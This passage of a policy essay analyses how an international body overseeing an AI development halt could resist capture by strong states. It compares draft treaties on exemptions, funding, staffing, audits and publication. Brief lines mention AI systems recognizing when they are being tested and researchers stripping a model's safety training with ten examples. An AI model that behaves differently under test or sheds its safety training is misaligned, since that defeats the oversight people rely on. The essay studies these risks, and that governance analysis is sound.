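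Both drafts also protect people who report violations and require parties to offer them asylum. This partly fills the gap in fire-alarm oversight, since an engineer might report lenient treatment that their company would keep quiet about.

### Disputes and the use of force

A state that suspects another of cheating must notify that state, which then has five days to explain. If that doesn't settle the matter, the council can investigate and decide whether there was a violation. It can then require closer monitoring or the surrender of hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend stronger action.

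Neither draft's dispute article provides for an appeal to an independent court. The articles also don't bar an accused council member from voting on its own case, though even the ICAO Council does. One biased vote might not matter on a council of fifteen, but on a council of two the accused could presumably block any finding against itself.

The drafts also let a party act alone if it has credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence. It may sabotage or seize equipment or, as a last resort, attack a data centre. The council reviews the action afterwards and can punish misuse. The drafts argue that states would use force in such a case anyway, and that explicit rules would deter cheating and limit abuse.

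That may be true, but it would leave enforcement mainly to states with strong armed forces and make inspection more threatening to other states. The agency would hold a register of every large cluster, and the ISIA notes mention that gathering chips in a few places makes them easier to strike. A government that feared an attack could distrust inspectors for the same reason Iran has given since 2025.

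### Who could end the halt

The ISIA treaty has no end date, and its article on duration sets no conditions for ending it. Amending the main text requires every party's acceptance, but an amendment recommended by the council passes unless a party rejects it within 90 days. Any single party could therefore keep the formal ban in force by refusing an amendment to lift it.

The ban's numerical limits are much easier to change. The secretariat can propose a new training ceiling, and a council majority can approve it. In principle, eight governments and a willing Director-General could raise the ceiling from 10²⁴ to 10²⁸ and end most of the halt without amending the main text. The treaty requires an amendment for "fundamental revisions" to an article's purpose, but it names no independent body to decide whether a technical change amounts to one.

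An exemption for a particular use, such as self-driving vehicles, needs a two-thirds vote of the council as well as the Director-General's judgement that the use is safe. It would therefore be harder to exempt one project than to raise the limit for everyone. This is probably an oversight, since the draft describes its numbers as guesses and its text as an illustration. In a real treaty, however, anyone seeking an exemption would have a reason to push for a higher general limit instead.

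Scher and colleagues' agreement also has no end date, and both council members would have to agree to end it. Outside the treaty text, Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for ending it: a field of safety research with years of success, wide agreement that its methods work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a cautious development project under global monitoring. They expect that meeting these conditions could take decades. The conditions are sensible but leave plenty of room to disagree about whether states have met them.

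Miotti would let the agency lift the cap if it had "compelling evidence" that it could safely build human-level AI and superintelligence. The agency would also research how to control such systems, so it would be judging its own work. While staff of an inspectorate might want to prolong a halt to keep their jobs, this agency's staff might want to end it so that they could build what they had spent years designing.

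All three texts also let a country withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests, with six months' notice in Miotti's treaty and twelve in the others. Under the two later drafts, a departing state must first give up or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment. A government that wanted to race ahead would probably not comply, and the later drafts cite North Korea's departure from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a case in which the penalties failed.

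### Proposals that would not stop development

A joint development project would raise some of the same questions about control. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* proposes that a group of countries build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI able to do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. Members would need the project's permission to use more than 10²⁷ operations to train any other system, a threshold a thousand times the ceiling in the halt treaties. Forethought presents the paper as unfinished work, and its author has since become less sure that such a project is desirable.

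Votes would be proportional to ownership, as in Intelsat, the organization that states created to run communications satellites. The United States would own 52 per cent, and eight other founding members would share 15 per cent. Another 10 per cent would go to all countries in good standing, and other countries and companies could buy the remaining 23 per cent. The United States could therefore take ordinary decisions alone and block any decision it opposed. Major decisions, such as when to release a system, would need two-thirds of the vote, which the founders together could just reach with their 67 per cent.

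Companies that buy shares get no votes. If they bought the whole 23 per cent and only voting shares counted, the United States would have 52 votes out of 77, or 67.5 per cent, and could take even major decisions alone. In a summary of the proposal, major decisions also require the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members, which would prevent this, but the draft treaty omits that condition.

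The smaller founders would have some protection outside the voting rules. Half of the project's computing power would be outside the United States, and every founder could shut down the data centres. The treaty is also explicitly temporary, with permanent arrangements due within five years of AGI or in 2045, whichever comes first. But by then AGI might have made its main owner too powerful for the others to bargain with.

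Forethought justifies an American majority by arguing that the United States would accept nothing less. But China, which Forethought would invite to buy a minority share, could easily conclude that the arrangement was designed to preserve American dominance. One study reviewed in Hatz (2025), *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, concludes that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because it seemed designed to do the same. The plan was an American proposal after the Second World War to put dangerous nuclear activities under an international authority.

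Belfield sets out several institutions that could work together, including a joint project in which the United States, its allies and private companies would carry out the largest training runs. Another is an International AI Agency, modelled on the IAEA, which would check how well countries regulate such runs. Countries that failed the check could not import the most advanced chips. He argues that AI is better suited to such import limits than nuclear technology in one respect, because many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three manufacturers, while the sensitive nuclear goods that exporting countries control have between 6 and 59 each. His agency would also spread the benefits of AI, so it would face the same conflict between promotion and control as the IAEA.

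Hatz summarizes several objections to the nuclear comparison. AI has uses throughout the economy, is harder to detect and comes mostly from private companies. Experts also disagree more about its dangers, and the technology changes quickly. Hatz replies that comparisons can be useful even where two fields differ, because we can learn from why a nuclear policy would fail for AI. This reply supports studying the IAEA more than it supports copying it. Belfield accepts that his own case would be much less convincing if developers could train leading systems with far less computing power or across many small sites.

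### How AI differs from uranium, viruses and aircraft

Because the AI chip supply chain is concentrated, a few countries could cut off a state that refused inspections. This gives a halt body leverage that the WHO lacks, but it also gives those countries unusual power over the body. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, and both halt drafts suggest that it accept inspections without becoming a party, much as it does with the IAEA. It would then have no vote, while China would sit on the council. Taiwan has already been excluded from the WHO and ICAO assemblies, so this arrangement seems likely to cause a dispute.

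Existing chips are harder to control than new ones. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Trained systems are harder still to control, since anyone can copy them at almost no cost. By the middle of 2025, between 50 and 100 systems had taken more than 10²⁴ operations to train, and developers had published many of them. No inspector could recall those copies, so the rules for them in both drafts are meant only to prevent substantial improvements.

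Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to the most advanced work. The ISIA could interview former AI researchers, track where they work and place auditors in organizations that used to do AI research. Some of the people best qualified to be its inspectors would therefore be among those it was inspecting.

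The limits would also become outdated quickly. The amount of uranium needed for a bomb changes little from year to year, but better methods have each year cut the computation needed for a given level of AI ability to about a third of the previous year's amount. If that continued for five years, developers could achieve with about 4 × 10²¹ operations what takes 10²⁴ today, which is below the level at which either draft requires a developer to report anything. A single invention can also cause a sudden drop. One study that Scher and colleagues cite estimates that the transformer design behind current language models reduced the computation needed by a factor of about seven.

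This is why both drafts restrict research as well as chips. The ISIA treaty covers work that would make advanced AI more capable or cheaper to develop, and research into kinds of AI that don't yet exist. A mandate this broad would be very hard to write precisely, and a vague mandate is part of one of the paths to slack Heldt and colleagues identified. But if the body couldn't extend its rules to new methods, developers might soon find a way around them.

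**The inspectors' own tools.** A halt body may need AI because its staff would have to examine training code and datasets far too large for people to read. The companies under inspection would probably make the best tools for this, so the body could come to rely on those companies much as the IAEA has relied on governments for satellite images. An AI tool with a flaw might also miss the same flaw in the systems it inspects, and Rost's point that AI systems can recognize tests applies to the inspectors' tools as well.

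Scher and colleagues doubt that early AGI would be trustworthy enough to solve the safety problems of more advanced AI, and the same doubt applies to using early AGI as an inspector. Older systems would be safer, because researchers would have had years to learn their weaknesses. A halt would at least give the body time to study the systems it uses before it had to replace them.

### What exists in 2026

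Current arrangements are voluntary and much more limited. In September 2026 Donald Trump and six technology companies signed a legally non-binding White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the leading AI developers, have promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. The United States and China have also agreed to hold a dialogue about AI.

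Evaluators invited by a company could learn much that governments don't know, but the company can restrict what they see or ask them to leave. The dialogue resembles the first steps in the staged plan that Scher and colleagues offer as one possible route to their agreement. In that plan, the two countries begin with joint declarations and limited information sharing, then set up secure communication channels and notify each other before large training runs. They test inspections only in the third stage and create the governing bodies in the fourth. No halt body exists, and neither the accord nor the dialogue gives anyone the power to inspect a data centre against its owner's wishes.

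## Which safeguards would protect a body overseeing an AI halt

A single exemption could make a halt fail, so a request for one is a good test of a halt body's rules. Suppose that the United States pays 30 per cent of the body's budget and hosts much of the world's AI hardware. In the fourth year of the halt, it asks to do one training run of 10²⁶ operations, a hundred times the ceiling in the draft treaties, and says the run is for medical research. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an estimate that the United States has about three-quarters of the world's computing performance in large AI clusters, and China about 15 per cent.

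### The request under the November 2025 proposal

Only council members pay dues under Scher and colleagues' agreement, so suppose the United States and China have admitted two more countries to the council. A request for an exception goes first to the Director-General. The technical body may authorize exceptions for activities the Director-General deems safe, including runs above the ceiling. The draft gives medical technology and self-driving vehicles as examples but has no criteria for judging whether an activity is safe.

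The Director-General's first four-year term is about to end, and every council member must agree to a second. The United States can therefore block reappointment if the Director-General refuses its request, and China can do the same if the Director-General consents. The United States can also withhold its dues. If it contributes 30 of a budget of 100, and fixed costs are 80, withholding its dues would leave the body 10 short of its fixed costs. The other three members would have to pay 43 per cent more to replace the money.

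Even if the Director-General agrees, any council member can veto the exemption. American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre must also approve every run above 10²² operations in writing, presumably including exempted ones. China could therefore stop the run at either stage, but it might prefer to allow it in return for an exemption of its own. If the other two council members went along, no other party could stop the deal, because none has a vote. The article on training provides for sharing information about declared runs only with the United States and China.

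The draft also lets the technical body give foreign inspectors less physical access to data centres that matter for national security. Scher and colleagues included this so that armies and intelligence agencies would accept monitoring, and they concede that other parties might think it unfair. If the United States had already obtained this limited-access status for a data centre, it might not need to ask for an exemption.

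The other route is the Director-General's power to change the training ceiling for 30 days when waiting would be a security risk. The article does not limit this power to lowering the ceiling, so the Director-General could also raise it. A cluster of 100,000 H100 chips could finish the whole run in about 12 days, so the Chinese inspector at the site might be the only remaining check.

### A narrow mandate with measurable triggers

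The Director-General has so much power over this request because the draft lets one person decide what "safe" means. The same vagueness would let an overcautious staff extend the halt to harmless research. A narrower treaty would list what the body may restrict and tie each power to something inspectors can measure. It would also list the permitted exemptions, each with its own test, and require a vote of the members to allow any other. The secretariat could tighten a limit for 30 days in an emergency, but only the members could loosen one.

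Scher and colleagues would rather limit AI systems' capabilities, but nobody can reliably predict those before training, and computing operations are fairly easy to count. They cite the 1974 treaty that capped American and Soviet underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons as a precedent for numerical limits. Experience with vaguer rules is less encouraging. A vague mandate was part of one of the two paths to slack that Heldt and colleagues found, and the WHO's Director-General has had wide latitude to decide which emergencies are "extraordinary".

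Precise rules miss dangers that their drafters did not foresee. Gomes describes an experiment in which researchers broke a model's safety training with as few as ten examples, for less than US$0.20. No limit on computation would catch that. Members would have to revise the numbers and definitions regularly, and each revision would give a government that wanted a higher limit another chance to get one.

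### One term for the head

Limiting the head to a single seven-year term would remove the pressure of reappointment. Members could dismiss the head only for listed kinds of misconduct, and an independent tribunal would review the dismissal before they could appoint a successor.

The tribunal that found in José Bustani's favour ruled long after members had replaced him. A halt body's tribunal would need to rule before a dismissal took effect, and within a fixed period, perhaps 60 days. The head would stay in office until it ruled, unless the tribunal suspended him or her.

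Under this rule, members could not remove a head who was merely incompetent or biased. The rule also makes the original choice more important. The American cable about Yukiya Amano suggests that a government may not need threats if it helps elect someone who already agrees with it, and here that person would hold the post for seven years. Members could require a large majority for the appointment, which would exclude some partisan candidates but make deadlock more likely. The treaty should therefore name who runs the body during a deadlock.

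### Limits on secondment and later jobs

An inspector who expects to return to a ministry, or hopes to join an AI company, has a reason to please a future employer. The halt body could employ all its inspectors itself and accept staff on loan only for work such as training and equipment. It could also have people who leave, including the head, wait two years on full pay before working for a government or company with a stake in its decisions.

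The waiting period would be expensive but affordable. If 300 inspectors each served seven years, about 43 would leave every year and about 86 would be in the waiting period at any time. Paying them would add 29 per cent to the inspectors' salary bill.

After American spying discredited the UN's first inspection commission in Iraq, the second employed its own inspectors and performed well. Scher and colleagues instead propose inspectors who openly represent the US and Chinese governments. These inspectors would watch each other closely while their governments disagreed, but both sides would approve an exemption from the halt that both governments wanted.

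The main drawback of these limits would be lost expertise. Few people understand the most advanced AI systems, and many of them would refuse a job that kept them out of the industry for two years afterwards. Those who stayed for decades might come to share one view of the danger. Staffing rules that favoured the secretariat usually accompanied slack, so the body would need some turnover even among inspectors it trusted.

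### Funding by formula, with a reserve

Members could agree on each state's share of the budget for five years at a time and pay into a reserve as large as the biggest payer's annual dues. Voluntary contributions would go into a common pool, so that nobody could pay only for inspections of a rival.

With a reserve of 30, the body could work normally for a year without American money. If it cut its spending by 15, the reserve would last two years. The founders would have to pay in most of the reserve at the start, because one that grew by 5 a year would hold only about 15 when the request arrived.

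The record supports a reserve more clearly than it supports the formula. Assessed dues already follow agreed scales, but the United States has still withheld them from several UN agencies. The World Intellectual Property Organization's fees protect it from such pressure, but they also leave a dissatisfied government with little financial leverage over its staff. A well-funded halt body could likewise ignore reasonable complaints, so members would need to keep the power to collectively cut its budget at the end of each five-year period.

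### The body's own inspection tools

A country with most of the hardware also controls the buildings, the power supply and the inspectors' visas. To depend on it less, the halt body could install permanent equipment at every large data centre. Scher and colleagues suggest tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and rerunning some of a company's declared computations to check the results. Inspectors could also require slow connections between chips, because current training methods pass far more data between chips than running a finished system does.

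Nuclear inspectors already use such equipment routinely. The IAEA uses more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals, according to a passage that Scher and colleagues quote. The equipment would not find secret sites, so the body would also need tips from governments, preferably from rivals, and would have to check them itself, as inspectors in Iraq did in 2002 and 2003. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably locate a data centre with 10,000 H100s, but finding clusters of fewer than 100 might be very difficult.

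Better tools make an inspectorate more intrusive. Its records would be useful to spies and air forces as well as to honest inspectors, and governments would have more reason to fear leaks and ambitious staff. The most convenient tools also carry the most risk. Among these tools, Scher and colleagues include chips that the council could switch off remotely, and a state that gained control of that system could disable its rivals' computers.

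### Publication by default

An exemption is easiest to grant when few people know about it. The body could publish every exemption request within a week, followed by its finding and reasons. It would withhold code, training data, security arrangements and anything else that would help someone build a dangerous system. An official outside the head's office would decide what to withhold, because the head could otherwise hide an embarrassing decision by calling it dangerous.

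Under Scher and colleagues' article on reviews, the Director-General may release detailed information if this seems necessary to reduce the risk of human extinction. That is a very high threshold, and it leaves the decision with the person under the most pressure. ICAO's members agreed in advance to publish the results of its safety audits, so the secretariat does not have to confront a government each time it publishes them.

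Publication could make companies less willing to admit mistakes, and governments would fight harder over the wording of a finding. It could also expose inspectors' methods while a case was still open. A fixed delay in publishing material from open investigations would help, as long as the body's head could not extend it alone.

### Separating findings from political decisions

Governments sometimes avoid finding a violation because they do not want the consequences, as the IAEA Board may have done with South Korea in 2004. A halt body could have a technical panel determine the facts and leave the response to the body's members. In the exemption case, the panel would determine whether the run met the treaty's conditions. Members could disagree with the panel's finding and act differently, but they could not change it.

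They could also give the panel's answer some force, as the Security Council did with the ombudsperson's recommendations on its terrorism list. A finding against an exemption could stand unless a large majority overturned it.

This arrangement makes the panel more powerful, so states and companies would try harder to influence its members. It also tempts experts to present a political judgement as a technical one. An expert can estimate the chance that a system will help someone make a weapon, but governments have to decide how large a chance to accept. They would need to decide before the request arrived, or the panel would in effect decide for them.

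### An outside auditor

The halt body's inspectors may favour one company, and its head may treat similar requests differently. To detect this, an auditor needs access to the body's offices, files and staff. The WHO's external auditor resigned when one regional office refused to give her information. The full membership could appoint the auditor and pay the auditor's salary from the common budget, so that neither the head nor a large donor could threaten the auditor's position.

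Repeating a random sample of inspections would catch widespread leniency but would probably miss a single favour. Suppose inspectors carry out 400 inspections a year and wrongly clear 20 sites. An auditor who correctly repeats 40 inspections chosen at random has a nearly 90 per cent chance of finding at least one error. If inspectors wrongly clear only one site, the chance is 10 per cent. The auditor should therefore review every exemption and every inspection of the largest data centres, and sample the rest.

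Inspectors who expect a second team to examine their work may become timid, or spend more time on paperwork than on inspecting the site. The auditor would hold many of the same secrets, so one more office could leak them. Members could use the audit to harass inspectors who had annoyed them, which is another reason to fix its scope in advance.

### Standing for public-interest groups

The people a bad exemption would harm are spread across the world, and few of them could follow the case. Vetted groups with access to the evidence could represent them and challenge the exemption before the tribunal.

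Giving such groups a formal place has some precedent. *International Bureaucrats and the Formation of Intergovernmental Organizations* (2012) describes how the governing board of UNAIDS, the joint UN programme on HIV/AIDS, came to reserve five seats for civil society representatives from different regions. Rich donor countries had asked the staff of the WHO and five other organizations to design the programme, and the staff discarded a long-standing UN norm against such seats. But UNAIDS coordinates health work and has no military secrets to protect. ICAO's environmental observer works under confidentiality rules more like those a halt body would have, but it has little power if the other participants ignore it.

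Outside groups can also push an organization away from its members' wishes. In Heldt and colleagues' study, wide access for outside groups was part of the other path to slack. A group that wanted a permanent ban on advanced AI might use every procedure to prolong the halt. Members could reduce both this risk and the risk of capture by limiting each group's term and requiring it to publish its funding sources.

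### The same request with the safeguards in place

The American request now goes to the technical panel. The head cannot grant it and has about three years left in a single term. Suppose the panel finds that a system trained at this scale would have abilities far beyond medicine, so the run does not fit any listed exemption. The panel publishes its conclusion, and a public-interest group or the auditor can challenge the evidence behind it.

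The United States can then ask the members to add an exemption. If the body has a council of 15, requires two-thirds of those entitled to vote and bars the applicant from voting, the United States needs ten of the other 14 votes. Any five of those governments could block the exemption, so a private bargain with China would no longer be enough. Under Article III of the ISIA treaty, the council would vote on a technical change if it had not reached consensus within 24 hours, which is far too little time for a small government to study the panel's finding. A vote on an exemption should come at least a month after the finding is published.

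The request is most likely to succeed at this vote. The United States openly threatened governments before the shipping vote of October 2025, and none of the nine safeguards protects governments from such threats. Publication would at least show each government's voters and rivals what it had agreed to.

If the United States withheld its dues, the reserve would keep the body working for a year, though it could repeat the request when the reserve was running out. The safeguards would have stopped the exemption, but the United States could still start the run without permission. If it did so at a declared data centre, measurements of power and network traffic should alert inspectors within hours. Only other governments could stop the run, and they would have most of the 12 days to respond with sanctions or stronger measures.

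### Whether formal rules would work

All nine safeguards are formal rules, and in Lall's data an organization's formal autonomy poorly predicted its autonomy in practice. Governments that wanted an exemption could ignore the panel, or agree informally never to publish anything about the largest data centres.

Lall's own theory partly answers this objection. He argues that governments damage their reputations when they break an organization's rules, and that the damage grows with the gap between what the rules require and what governments do. Clear rules therefore make interference more damaging to a government's reputation, even if they cannot prevent it. His measure of formal autonomy also omits most of the safeguards discussed here, including tribunals, audits and independent evidence. This omission weakens the objection slightly, but it also means that his data provide no evidence that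 these safeguards would work.

Some safeguards depend less than others on governments continuing to obey. A government can break a ban on instructing staff the day after signing it, and outsiders may never know. It cannot easily take back money already in a reserve or make people forget a published finding. Removing cameras from a data centre would itself alert the inspectors. Founders who doubt that members will follow the rules should put most of their effort into reserves, publication and cameras before the halt begins.

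Lall's other safeguard is to build alliances outside national governments. Charities, companies and other international organizations can lobby politicians, publicize the damage from interference, organize opposition to a powerful state and provide money. He expects these alliances to work only if the partners do substantial work with the organization, share its aims and have large resources relative to its own. In his data, he counted partners' resources as large only if they spent more than ten times as much as the organization.

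A halt body would struggle to find one ally that met all three conditions. Safety researchers and academies of science might share its aims but have little money. AI companies have far more money, and those that had stopped their own large training runs would have a strong reason to oppose a competitor's exemption. But many of these companies would also lobby to end the halt. The body could use their help against the American request without trusting them on other matters.

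Technical complexity is another source of autonomy in Lall's account, because governments may struggle to see how a specialist proposal will affect them and so leave it to the staff. This would protect a halt body from most of its members, but much less from the United States and China, which can call on experts at least as good as the inspectors.

### Whether strong states would join

The objection about strong states is harder to answer, because a halt would fail without some of them. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States stopped alone, and that the next competitor would probably need a couple of years if only those two countries stopped. They also expect powerful states to join only when membership serves their security and economic interests. A government that already leads in AI might reject a treaty that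 took away its veto and its vote on its own exemptions.

The other governments could not solve this by founding a body without the country that has most of the hardware, because a halt would have to include it. After the 1973 oil crisis, some members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of industrialized countries, used its unanimity rule to block joint action on energy. *International Bureaucrats and the Formation of Intergovernmental Organizations* recounts how the majority moved this work to a new body, the International Energy Agency. The United States led that majority, so the case shows only that states can bypass a few reluctant members.

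A more promising reply is that by giving up influence over the body, a strong state would get inspections of its rivals that it could rely on. The United States could not rely on inspections of Chinese data centres by a body that China could influence, and China would have the same problem with inspections of American ones. To get an inspectorate that its rival cannot control, each has to give up control too. A government that took the danger of superintelligence seriously would probably accept this bargain, while one that mainly wanted to stay ahead might prefer a weaker body and its own spies.

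States could also keep the decisions that matter most to them. The body would establish facts, and governments would decide how to punish a violation, where to set the ceiling and when to lift the halt. This should reassure a government that fears an unelected staff could hold back its industry forever. The conflict between renewal and repeal would remain, because a state whose consent is needed to lift the halt could prolong it by refusing.

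Membership could bring practical benefits too. In Scher and colleagues' draft, only parties may own large clusters of AI chips, and exporters would normally refuse to sell chips to anyone else. That would give most countries a strong incentive to join. The incentive would be weaker for the United States, where Nvidia designs most of the world's AI chips, and for China, which is developing its own supply chain.

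Scher and colleagues mention several ways to make leaving harder but left them out of the draft. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's large clusters, or new chips could require regular approval from several countries to keep working. Either system could stop the American run if the United States began it without permission. But a government that refused independent inspectors would hardly accept a foreign off switch, and the approval system would become an obvious target for capture.

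Letting the strongest states keep their privileges would also give smaller countries less reason to enforce the halt. Gomes argues that restricting AI without offering supervised alternatives pushes people towards unsupervised ones. He cites a case in which American authorities broke up a network that had smuggled at least US$160 million of restricted Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. A government asked to police chip smuggling might do little if the United States and China could exempt themselves.

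Negotiators might therefore have to accept American and Chinese vetoes at first and add safeguards that can work alongside them. The best candidates are permanent inspection equipment, a reserve paid in advance and a published finding on every exemption, because a strong state that intended to comply would lose little from them. Limits on the vetoes could wait for the review conferences that Scher and colleagues propose holding every three years, although under their draft the council would still have to agree. Until then, the United States could get its exemption whenever the rest of the council consented, but they would have to grant it publicly, and anyone could compare the decision with the technical finding.
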